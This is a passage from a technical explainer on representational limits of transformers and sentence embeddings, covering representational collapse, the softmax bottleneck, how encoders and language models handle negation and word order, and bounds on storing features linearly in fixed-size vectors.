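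Averaging over the generated tokens gave an agreement of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt's tokens, where averaging did no better than the best single token. The improvement from averaging generated tokens disappeared when the researchers paired captions with the wrong images, so it doesn't come merely from averaging out noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that different generated tokens carry complementary parts of the meaning. Their measure describes similarities across a whole collection, so it cannot show what any one state contains. But the result is a reason not to treat the last state as the model's complete understanding of a text, even after the model has written a long answer.

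### States that are too close together

For the model itself, it matters less whether anyone can reconstruct the text than whether a difference between two texts can change the next token. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to a start marker with the value 0 and to n ones with the value 1. Its output is

n / (n + 1)

The head outputs 0.909 for 10 ones and 0.917 for 11, but 0.9804 for 50 and 0.9808 for 51. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the outputs for 50 and 51 ones round to the same number and the two counts can no longer be distinguished.

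In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version for whole transformers. They compared a text with a copy that repeats its last token. As the text grows, the last-token states of the two versions become arbitrarily close, provided that positional information fades with distance. They called this representational collapse. It is compatible with injectivity, since the gap between the states can shrink towards zero without reaching it, but at limited precision the difference eventually disappears.

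In Gemma 7B, the last token's states for a row of about 50 ones and for the same row with an extra one differed by close to the smallest amount the number format could represent. With varied digits, the states approached each other more slowly as the row grew longer. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart, which is an easy remedy for prompts known to contain long repetitions.

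The researchers also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones followed by a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. In counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, even with a prompt to work step by step, and the model often answered 100, as if it were estimating rather than counting.

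It is less clear how much of this is due to collapse. Barbero and colleagues measured hidden states in Gemma but failures in Gemini, so the connection between the two is inferred. Gemini's answers also improved considerably when a hint was added that the last digit was not necessarily a one. A hint cannot restore a digit that the model has lost, so in those cases the zero must still have been available in the context, and the last position had failed to pick it up.

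Counting is also hard because attention weights add up to one. The average of five identical vectors is the same as the average of six, so a transformer with neither position information nor the restriction to earlier tokens couldn't count repeated tokens at all. Those two features make counting possible, but the model has to learn to extract the number from them. The tests are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but the theorem applies to any transformer that meets its assumptions.

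Ordinary text is less prone to collapse than rows of ones. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between last-token states rises quickly as short texts get longer, then levels off. They also found that 4-bit and 8-bit weights increased the smallest distances in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, although Barbero and colleagues had warned that lower precision would make states merge sooner. These results don't quite conflict with the warning, which concerns the precision of the states themselves and texts that differ only by repetition. The later tests lowered the precision of the weights and used varied texts.

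### Why a token's position matters

Barbero and colleagues also studied how strongly the last state can react to a small change in an earlier token. Information from that token can reach the final position directly or by way of tokens in between. Their bound adds up all the routes:

sensitivity to token i ≤ C × Σ (product of the weights along each route from i to the last token)

where C is a constant, and each weight combines attention with the running sum that a token keeps at its own position. In a model with three layers, there are 105 routes from "staff" at the start of the hospital rule to the full stop at the end, but only one from the full stop to itself. Other things being equal, early tokens therefore have more opportunities to influence the result. The researchers call the resulting loss of sensitivity over-squashing, a term from the study of graph neural networks, in which information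 travels along the links of a graph.

The bound helps explain why Gemini was better at copying the first digit than the last. But it is only an upper limit, and the attention weights can affect it more than the number of routes does, so it does not imply that later words have little effect. The proof also treats those weights as independent of the input, which leaves out the main way a model can respond to a particular word, by attending to it more.

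*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) reviews later work on countermeasures. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which typically has a small value vector and so adds little to the result. This pattern may slow the mixing of the other tokens and keep their states distinct, and removing it makes models worse. Another method adds "pause" tokens, which carry no text but give the model extra positions at which to compute. They help more at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. Lee suggests that they give information from the last words more routes to the output, but doesn't test this explanation.

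Lee also calls the last token the most squashed of all, because it has to take in information from the entire text. The comparison with graphs is looser here than it seems, because the last token can attend directly to any earlier token in every layer, whereas information from a distant point in a graph may have to pass through a narrow bridge. Most of what the last token needs from "unless the patient agrees" can therefore reach it without passing through the words in between.

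### From one vector to 128,000 scores

Even a state that contains everything relevant has to be turned into probabilities for the next token. A language model gives each token v in its vocabulary an output vector w and computes

P(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h)

where h is the last-token state after a final normalization and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is a comparison by dot products, as in a search engine, with tokens in place of documents.

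The same geometric limits therefore apply. Suppose states have two coordinates and the output vectors of "north", "east", "south" and "west" point in those directions. For each of the four words, there is a state that makes it the most likely, but no state can divide nearly all the probability equally between "north" and "south". Those two words would need equal scores, and then either "east" or "west" would score higher than both, or all four would tie.

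*Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the general result, known as the softmax bottleneck, from Yang and colleagues. The result concerns a table of the true log-probability of every next token in every context, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank exceeds the width of the state by more than one, no setting of the weights reproduces the table exactly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit on the rank is 4,097, while the table has 128,000 columns.

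This rules out certain combinations of probabilities, but a model can still choose the correct next token. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, for any vocabulary size. The construction that Wang, Yin and colleagues used for search also works here, so 2k dimensions are enough to rank any k tokens first. With 4,096 dimensions, any 2,048 tokens can rank first, though perhaps by tiny margins.

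Whether the bottleneck causes errors in practice depends on how complicated real next-token distributions are. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested this with the Pythia models, whose training data are public. For about 84,000 strings from these data, Izzo counted how often each token came next. He then fitted free vectors to reproduce these frequencies through the same formula. The vectors had 2,560 coordinates, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

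The free vectors came much closer to the real frequencies than any trained model did, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. So on this sample, the width of the state explains little of the models' error. But the models had to make about 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the free vectors would fit as well for many more strings. The free vectors also had an advantage because no network had to compute them from text, as with the free document vectors in the experiment by Weller and colleagues.

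The earlier *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) instead attributes significant errors in next-token distributions to the bottleneck. Its method of choosing tokens accounts for the bottleneck and had clear advantages when only a few next tokens were acceptable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. These findings can both be right, since the bottleneck may distort the probabilities of some unlikely tokens and still account for little of the total error.

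Godey and Artzi think the bottleneck does more harm during training. After each prediction, training computes how the score of every token in the vocabulary should change. To reach the rest of the network, this signal must pass backwards through the output vectors, which reduce its dimension from the size of the vocabulary to the width of the state. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, this step removed 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude.

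The researchers also trained eight models with the same transformer layers but artificially narrowed outputs, because the 95% loss doesn't mean that models learn 95% less. The model with 4,096 output dimensions reached the same error as the one with 32 after training on a sixteenth as much text. In a more realistic comparison, increasing the dimensions from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

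They then invented a language in which every text is a single token repeated. A transformer with states of 576 numbers can represent this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. In training, it learned the pattern with small vocabularies, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. Each token still appeared about 300 times on average in the training data. The state was wide enough, and the failure came from the training signal.

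## Negation and word order in both kinds of model

The best-known complaints about embeddings are that they lose negation and word order. Both are easy to test by adding "not" to a sentence or swapping two of its words. If a model treats the two versions alike, its vectors may have lost the information. But the vectors may still contain it in a form that the next step can't use, or the model may use it but give more weight to something else.

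### Negation in sentence encoders

Sentence encoders often give a statement and its denial similar vectors. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 before and after they retrained it. The table gives the cosine similarities.

| Compared sentence | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
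|---|---|---|
| Denial, calling global warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt, pointing to a lack of evidence | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The original encoder placed the denial closer to the statement than it placed the emphatic agreement. The retrained encoder put the three sentences in the right order.

For the retraining, Truong and colleagues used about 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 had rewritten each one in four negated versions and two hedged versions, which used words such as "probably". Contrastive training pulled the hedged versions towards the original and pushed the negated ones away. Not all the negations used the word "not". For a sentence about a plane in flight, one negated version described the plane as grounded.

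They tested the retrained encoder on NevIR, a search benchmark built from pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own relevant document. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. An encoder that ignored negation completely would tend to rank the same document first both times and score close to zero. The original encoder scored 8.1%, which suggests that it mostly ignored the contrast. The retrained encoder scored 40.6%.

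The retrained encoder still turns each text into one vector, and the vectors are still compared by cosine, so those two steps alone can't explain the original failure. Much of it came from training that did too little to separate the vectors of a sentence and its negation. The original vectors probably did encode negation, at least for short texts, but in differences too small to affect the cosine much. Vec2Text reconstructed most 32-token passages word for word from a different encoder's vectors, which would hardly be possible if those vectors didn't encode small words like "not".

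The repair also lowered the encoder's average score on general retrieval tasks from 43.1 to 35.8, although its average over all 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. Truong and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, which is common when a model is retrained for a new purpose.

Sentence embeddings may also place a statement close to its negation because search often requires it. Someone who searches for "May staff share a record with a relative?" needs the rule that forbids it. A single cosine can't rate two sentences as close and also mark them as opposites.

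Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that read the query and both documents in one prompt, scored 74.0% on NevIR without special training. It is far larger than the encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reading the texts together.

### Whether one vector can reject a concept

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that better training can't fix the way models such as CLIP fail on one kind of negation. These models have one encoder for images and one for text, and compare the two vectors by their dot product. When a user asks for a car but no traffic light, the models return mostly pictures with traffic lights.

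The argument assumes that every concept has its own direction. An image has a coordinate α for each concept, which is positive if the image shows the concept and zero if it doesn't. The query has a coordinate β for each concept, and the score is the sum of the products α × β. Take two images whose vectors are the same except that the second also shows a traffic light. Then

score of first image − score of second image = −α × β

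where α is the second image's traffic-light coordinate and β is the query's. The first image wins only if β is negative.

Training pulls the query towards its matching images, none of which shows a traffic light. Their average is zero in the traffic-light coordinate, so the pull has no effect on β. If the query vector must have length 1, the vector that best matches those images has β = 0. Such a query ignores traffic lights, which Kim and colleagues call dilution, rather than counting them against an image, which they call rejection.

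However, the two images tie only if we ignore that these encoders scale every vector to length 1, so a larger traffic-light coordinate leaves less of that length for the car coordinate. Suppose the first image is (1, 0) and the second is (0.71, 0.71), with the car in the first coordinate. A query of (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 0.71, which is the right order even though β is zero. A query of (0.8, −0.6) widens the gap, with scores of 0.8 and 0.14. A single vector can therefore encode the rejection of a concept if training produces a negative coordinate for it.

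The theorem also covers only the part of contrastive training that pulls matching pairs together. The other part pushes the query away from wrong images, and any wrong image with a traffic light lowers β. But it also lowers the query's coordinates for other things that appear in wrong images, such as dogs and umbrellas. To single out traffic lights, training would need many wrong images that match the query in everything else.

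Kim and colleagues doubt that even such examples would be enough. They approximate the text encoder as a sum of fixed token vectors. In their imagined training set, "without" occurs in every negated caption but each concept is rarely negated, so the encoder mostly learns a general shift for "without". But such a sum is the same for "a car without a traffic light" and "a traffic light without a car". The approximation removes the context that a transformer could use to tell them apart. An earlier finding supports their doubt better. After retraining on negated captions, one encoder mapped its "not" phrases to a single point regardless of what they negated.

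They also prove that a vector of length 1 can't push strongly against everything an image lacks. With 10,000 absent concepts, the push against each is at most about 0.01. This limit matters little for ordinary queries, which exclude one or two things.

Their experiments used a new benchmark whose galleries mix images of the wanted object alone with images that also contain the unwanted one. The scores below are for the same small version of CLIP. A score of 100 would mean that every correct image ranked above every confusing one.

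| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.2 |
| Three versions retrained to improve their handling of language or negation | 64.4 to 72.9 |
| Negated concept's direction removed from the query | 73.2 |
| Same removal, plus a separate penalty for images that match the negated concept | 82.8 |

The last row is Kim and colleagues' own method. It computes the penalty from the image's existing vector, so that vector already contained the information that the image shows a traffic light. A simple version of the penalty would not even need a second score. If t is the query vector, f the image vector, e the traffic-light direction and w the weight of the penalty, then

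t · f − w (e · f) = (t − w e) · f

and the right-hand side is an ordinary comparison with one query vector. The actual penalty has a threshold that adapts to each image, which a single query vector can't reproduce, and some of the gain may come from that.

The evidence therefore favours training as the main cause, though retraining has so far worked only in part. The argument about rejection is also weaker for text than for images. A photograph has no mark for a missing traffic light, but the hospital rule contains the word "not", so an encoder can represent "is a prohibition" as a positive feature. The argument applies better to searches such as "rules on records that don't concern relatives", where the right documents don't mention relatives. Kim and colleagues note that their result doesn't directly apply to models that generate text, because those models don't score a query by a single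 dot product.

### How a language model processes "not"

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same weakness inside language models. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, giving 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and the other "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has its own correct answer, here "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

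At the end of the prompt, let

d = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

The model is right on the negated prompt if d is positive. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 95.2% of the affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. The five other models, of similar size, scored between 45.2% and 57.6% on the negated ones.

A second measure shows that the rate near 50% is not the result of guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked whether d was higher for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one, and in Llama it was higher in 97.4% of pairs. Suppose d is −6 for the affirmative prompt and −1 for the negated one. "Frog" then goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to less than three times as likely, so "not" has had a large effect even though the model still gives the wrong answer.

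The researchers then traced that effect through the layers. They took the hidden states at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", and looked for a direction that separates the negated prompts from the affirmative ones. By layer 4 of 32, such a direction separated held-out prompts almost perfectly. By then, attention has copied information about "not" to the position of the word it negates.

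This shows only that the word's presence is easy to read at that position. To find out where the model uses it, Zhou and colleagues restricted the final token to attending only to itself and the first token of the input, in a few layers at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14, so the negated answer depends on something that the final token's attention carries there.

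Zhou and colleagues examined what the attention output carries by converting it into scores for the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state. For "not gas", the output promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". In more than 80% of the examples, another language model found at least one token related to the negated concept among the ten most promoted in some layer from 10 to 18. In more than 30%, it found tokens related to the original concept among the most suppressed ones. They conclude that models mainly construct a representation of the negated concept and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original one. The test behind the 80% figure was lenient, since the judge could look for a match among about 90 tokens per example, but the test for suppression was equally lenient.

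Disabling attention around layer 17 instead raised accuracy. Some attention heads there promote words that often occur with the concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian", whether or not the concept is negated. When the researchers disabled attention at the final token from a chosen layer onwards, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to as much as 67.8%. The other five models reached between 64.2% and 68.7%. At that layer, accuracy on affirmative prompts was almost normal.

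These results come from the best of all the layers tried, so one should expect slightly worse results on new prompts. The intervention also leaves about a third of the answers wrong. Still, it shows that for many prompts the model had the information it needed but later layers outweighed it. Checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with public training records, suggest that the bias comes from pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then partly recovered and levelled off.

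All six are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The prompts also test only explicit negation words such as "not", leaving out forms like "unhappy" and "seldom".

### Why models repeat the answer they should avoid

Newer models with further training also fail on explicit negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" For the questions a model had answered correctly in their original form, they measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

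| Model | Repeated its original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |

These rates don't measure how often the models would misread a negated rule. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous but deliberately didn't require them to sound natural. Few people would ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a reader might well think the question was a mistake. NevIR is closer to the hospital's situation because the model has to identify which passage fits a negated query.

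Models wrongly repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. When they did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new ones were of the right kind, such as another city in place of "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues examined four of the models and described Gemma 3-12B in most detail. Negation shifts the hidden state at the prompt's final token in much the same direction whatever the question is about. In layer 22, the cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their mean averaged 0.853. Subtracting the mean shift from the state at a slightly later layer restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the model depends on this direction.

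After this shift, some attention heads in the later layers attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities. Some feed-forward units in these layers also promote a particular city, such as Paris.

The promoted answer is usually a favourite for its category and depends little on which answer the model has to avoid. If the favourite is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it. The model also repeats the original answer when the suppression is too weak. When the model avoided the original answer, negation had cut one head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it repeated that answer, the same head still gave those words 17.2% of its attention, down from 38.1%. When the researchers took the cases where the model had repeated the original answer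 and doubled the change in the feed-forward units, the model repeated it in only 58.6% of them.

Both studies find that information about the negation reaches the final token mostly through other tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' prompts it passes through the negated concept, and in Yoon and colleagues' prompts it passes largely through the words that name the category. The direct route from "not" to the final token had little effect in Gemma.

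The two papers disagree about what goes wrong afterwards. Zhou and colleagues describe a sound mechanism that a separate shortcut in later attention layers overrides. Yoon and colleagues find fault with the mechanism itself, which lowers the original answer and raises a favoured one without comparing the two. The papers also differ over the alternative answer. In Zhou and colleagues' account it depends on what the prompt negates, as with "solid" for "not gas", while in Yoon and colleagues' account Paris can serve as the alternative to many capitals.

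The prompts may explain part of this. "Not gas" and "not near the ocean" have natural opposites that a model can construct, but "not the capital of Spain" has none, so any other city satisfies it. The first study also used base models, while the second used mostly models trained to follow instructions. Each account may be right for its own prompts, but nobody has yet run both analyses on the same questions and model.

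Neither account says that the information is absent, and a training method that Yoon and colleagues derived from theirs supports this. It takes the change that negation already causes in the model's scores and multiplies it:

target scores = original scores + b × (negated scores − original scores)

The value of b is the smallest, at or above 1, that lets another answer overtake the original by a set margin. This margin is wider if the model was more confident. Training Gemma 3-12B towards these targets on questions from one benchmark raised the share of changed answers on the other five from 46.9% to 85.0%. At least 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind, and the average on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7. The only information about negation that the targets add to what the model already had is how strongly to apply it.

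Encoders and language models therefore fail on negation for related reasons. Both learn from ordinary text that "amphibian" goes with "frog" and that statements about global warming go together, and these associations can outweigh a short word that reverses the meaning. Pooling isn't the common factor, because the language models had "not" in their cache throughout and had already carried it to the right positions.

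### Word order and who did what

"The boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy" contain the same words, so they test whether a model represents who did what. Averaging word vectors that ignore context gives both sentences the same vector, but Conneau and colleagues found that some information about word order survives averaging when the word vectors depend on context. For encoders, it is still unclear whether the differences are large enough to matter when a system compares two sentence vectors.

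Image-text models often fail to capture negation and word order. Kim and colleagues cite a benchmark called ARO, on which CLIP largely ignored word order, behaving as if a caption were a bag of words. CLIP learned by matching captions to images, and a caption's words alone are usually enough to pick out its image, so the training probably did little to make it sensitive to word order.

A language model's training does reward tracking word order, because the next word often depends on who did what. The architecture also distinguishes word orders from the start. In "the boy kicked the ball", the state at "kicked" can include information from "boy" but not from "ball", which comes later. In "the ball kicked the boy", only "ball" is available at the verb. The cached keys and values for the two sentences therefore differ at the verb and at the second noun, and the model can use them separately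 when answering a later question.

A model also has to track which property belongs to which thing, a task called binding. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, a record of the four words isn't enough to tell what colour the square is. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models bind an entity to its attribute by adding matching vectors to the states of both. When the researchers intervened on these vectors, the model's answers about which attribute belonged to which entity changed accordingly. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

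The dictionary experiment by Zeng and colleagues also involves binding, since the model had to return the value paired with the right key. These results show that the models don't treat their context as an unordered collection of words. Models may still confuse roles in a long sentence, because keeping subject and object apart there is harder than pairing a key with a value.

Such labels would help little after averaging. If a sentence embedding were only the sum of the vectors for the four words and their labels, "green square, blue circle" and "blue square, green circle" would get the same embedding, because each word and each label occurs equally often in both. To tell them apart, an encoder would have to combine the words with their labels before pooling, for instance in a feature that represents "green square" as a whole.

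### A comparison with the human brain

A brain-imaging study seems to extend the criticism about word order to large language models. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences and concluded that transformers don't represent sentence meaning as the brain does.

The sentences came in six groups of 18, and those within a group used mostly the same words. One group starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes a version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Pairing the sentences within each group gives 918 pairs that are hard to tell apart by their words alone.

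For each pair, the researchers measured how similar the two brain responses were and how similar a model's representations of the two sentences were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities, adjusting for sentence length. A model matches the brain well if its representations are similar for sentences that produce similar brain activity.

The conclusion depends on how the researchers measured similarity in each model. The main "Transformer" result is the average of the correlations for five models: ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embedding model. Each model represented a whole sentence as a single vector. The researchers standardised every coordinate across the sentences and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's model are sentence encoders, and none of the five is a large language model of the kind used in chatbots.

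The simplest baseline averaged context-free word vectors from a collection called ConceptNet, leaving out very common words. The most successful model, VerbNet-CN, used the same vectors but first sorted the words by role, such as agent, patient or location. It then averaged the vectors within each role and compared the sentences role by role.

The sentences about the boy and the ball show the difference. The baseline gives both the same vector, with a cosine of 1. VerbNet-CN scores each shared role as 0.5 plus the cosine, with a weight of 3 for the verb and 2 for each main participant. If "boy" and "ball" have a cosine of 0.2, the two sentences score

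(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7) / 7 = 1.04

while two identical sentences score 1.5. The word vectors haven't changed, so the whole difference comes from keeping the roles separate.

In a second experiment, 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the pairs that shared most of their words.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
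|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, one vector per sentence | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graphs of each sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors grouped by role (VerbNet-CN) | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | not reported | 0.838 |
| Human ratings | close to 0 | – |

The transformers did much better than the plain average on both measures, so their sentence vectors reflect word order, but not enough. OpenAI's encoder gave sentences with swapped roles higher similarity scores than people did. This is direct evidence for the complaint about sentence encoders, and it doesn't depend on the brain data.

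The brain correlations are harder to interpret because all of them are small and people's own ratings hardly correlate with brain activity either. A low correlation therefore can't by itself show that a representation misses the meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that people processed the sentences differently in the two tasks, since raters compared pairs directly while people in the scanner read one sentence at a time.

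They also tested the large language model Llama 3 one layer at a time. On the pairs that shared most of their words, the first two layers had strongly negative correlations with brain activity, as the average of word vectors did. The next two layers had slightly positive correlations, though sentence length and visual similarity appear to have dominated these early layers. From about the fifth layer on, the correlations were moderately negative and nearly constant. The comparison again used the similarity between whole-sentence representations, which Llama doesn't compute when it generates text.

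The GPT-4 test was closer to ordinary use. The model received both sentences in one prompt and rated their similarity, and its ratings matched people's better than any other method's did. Fodor and colleagues accept that language models can interpret sentence structure and say that their results don't show otherwise. They claim instead that transformers don't combine this information into a sentence representation like the brain's. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the cosine between two sentence vectors gives too little weight to who did what. VerbNet-CN itself got that information from GPT-4, which assigned the words to their roles.

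## Limits of storing and reading features linearly

Pooling explains some of the failures described so far, and training explains others. Vector size also limits both sentence encoders and language models. Each vector has a fixed number of coordinates to hold all the features that the system records about a text or a token. How many features fit depends on how the system writes them into the vector and reads them back.

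### Storing features and reading them

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as a single claim, into two claims, one about storing features and one about reading them.

Under the first, called linear representation, every feature has its own direction in the vector space. The vector f of a text is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

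f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, aᵢ is its direction, and A is the matrix whose columns are these directions. For the hospital rule, the feature "is a prohibition" might have a strength of 1 and "is about parking" a strength of 0.

The second claim, linear accessibility, is that every feature has a linear probe, a vector bᵢ whose dot product with f comes within a small error ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum for f gives

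bᵢ · f = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

where j runs over all the other features. The probe works if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the remaining terms nearly vanish. Those remaining terms are the interference.

Researchers who steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states rely on the first claim, and those who train linear probes rely on the second. The model's next layer also depends on the second claim being true, because it starts by taking weighted sums of the coordinates.

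### Three features in two dimensions

Let "is a prohibition" have the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a relative" the direction (0.6, 0.8). If we probe for each feature with its own direction, a rule that mentions a relative but forbids nothing gets a prohibition reading of 0.6 instead of 0, and a rule with both features gets 1.6 instead of 1.

A better probe for prohibitions is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 1, and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The probe (0, 1.25) does the same for relatives. So two features can overlap in direction without interfering, as long as each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

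Now add a third feature, "mentions the police", with the direction (0, 1). This is superposition, because there are more features than dimensions. The new direction is a combination of the other two:

(0, 1) = 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.75 × (1, 0)

A probe that gives 0 for relatives and 0 for prohibitions therefore also gives 0 for the police. Any probe that gives 1 for the police must give a reading of at least 0.5 in absolute value for either relatives or prohibitions.

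The vector may still contain the information exactly. If we know that every rule has at most one of the three features, we can explain the vector (0, 1) as the police feature at strength 1, or as relatives at 1.25 and prohibitions at −0.75. Ignoring signs, the total strengths are 1 and 2, and choosing the explanation with the smaller total gives the right answer here and for the other two features. This method is not linear because it compares whole explanations instead of taking one weighted sum per feature.

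### How many dimensions each kind of reading needs

Suppose there are m features in all and at most k of them are active in any one text. A classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, is that about

k log(m/k)

dimensions are enough to recover every strength exactly, using the method of the smallest total. Garg and colleagues ask what happens if every feature has to have a linear probe. They prove that the vector then needs at least about

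(k² / log k) log(m/k)

dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough. Both expressions leave out constants that depend on the error ε.

The total number of features has little effect on the dimensions needed in either case, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Under the formula k² log m, doubling the dimensions lets a system square the number of features. The number of features active at once matters more, and linear reading needs many more dimensions to handle the same number of active features.

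To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose the directions at random, with every coordinate equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and use each direction as its own probe. Two such vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of around 1/√d. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features can't add more than ε to any reading. The probability that a given pair exceeds this is at most

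2 exp(−dε² / 2k²)

and there are about m²/2 pairs, so all of them are likely to be safe once d is a little above 4k² log m / ε². For 100,000 features and an error below 0.5, the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would be enough for only four active features. That figure is a guarantee for the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations do much better.

The lower bound is harder to prove because, as the two-feature example showed, overlapping directions need not cause interference. Garg and colleagues therefore look at the table of all the numbers bᵢ · aⱼ, with a row for each probe and a column for each direction. If the probes read every feature perfectly, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank would be m. But the vectors have only d coordinates, so the rank can't exceed d. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that a table of low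 rank with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal.

The proof needs more than one large entry, because a single interfering feature does limited harm. The same argument applies to any sufficiently large subset of the features, so each of these subsets contains a pair that interferes. The features can be treated as points in a graph, with a line between any two that interfere. By Turán's theorem, if every large group of points contains a line, the graph must have many lines. Some probe must then interfere with at least 2k features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and a text with exactly k of those features pushes the reading past the allowed error.

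A real network layer also adds a constant to each weighted sum and applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. In the example above, the probe (−0.5, 1) gives 1 for the police, 0.5 for relatives and −0.5 for prohibitions. A threshold of 0.75 would remove the error if only one feature is present at full strength. But an activation function that always rises with its input never reverses the order of two readings, so if it separates texts with a feature from texts without it, a threshold on the weighted sum would too. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds for such functions, even if every feature is either present or absent. Their proof doesn't strictly cover the functions in many language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, which dip slightly for negative inputs.

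### A whole text or a single token

The two systems differ in how many features one vector has to hold. A pooled vector must carry the features of a whole text, whereas the state of one token needs only those that matter at its position. If the hidden states of all tokens use the same directions, averaging n of them gives

e = (Az₁ + … + Azₙ) / n = A × (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n

where zₜ now stands for the list of all feature strengths at token t. Any feature that is active at one token is active in the average, but weaker.

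Suppose ten token states each have k active features at strength 1, and no two states share a feature. If any two feature directions overlap by at most μ, reading a feature from one state gives a signal of 1 with interference of at most about kμ. Averaging the ten states reduces each feature's strength to 0.1 but makes ten times as many features active, so the interference can still reach about kμ. Restoring the original ratio of signal to interference requires overlaps ten times smaller, which takes a hundred times as many dimensions if the directions are random.

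The table applies the three formulas to 100,000 features with every unknown constant set to 1, so the last column is more informative than the dimensions.

| Formula | 10 active features | 100 active features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear reading, enough | 92 | 691 | 7.5 times |
| Linear reading, at least | 400 | 15,000 | 37.5 times |
| Linear reading, enough | 1,151 | 115,129 | 100 times |

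Garg and colleagues do not compare pooled vectors with token states, and their bounds give only a rough idea of the difference. Neighbouring tokens share many features, such as the language and topic of the text, so pooling ten states won't multiply k by ten. Attention may also bring a good deal of information about other tokens into a token's state. And an encoder can avoid interference by leaving out features that its training does not reward, though it then loses detail.

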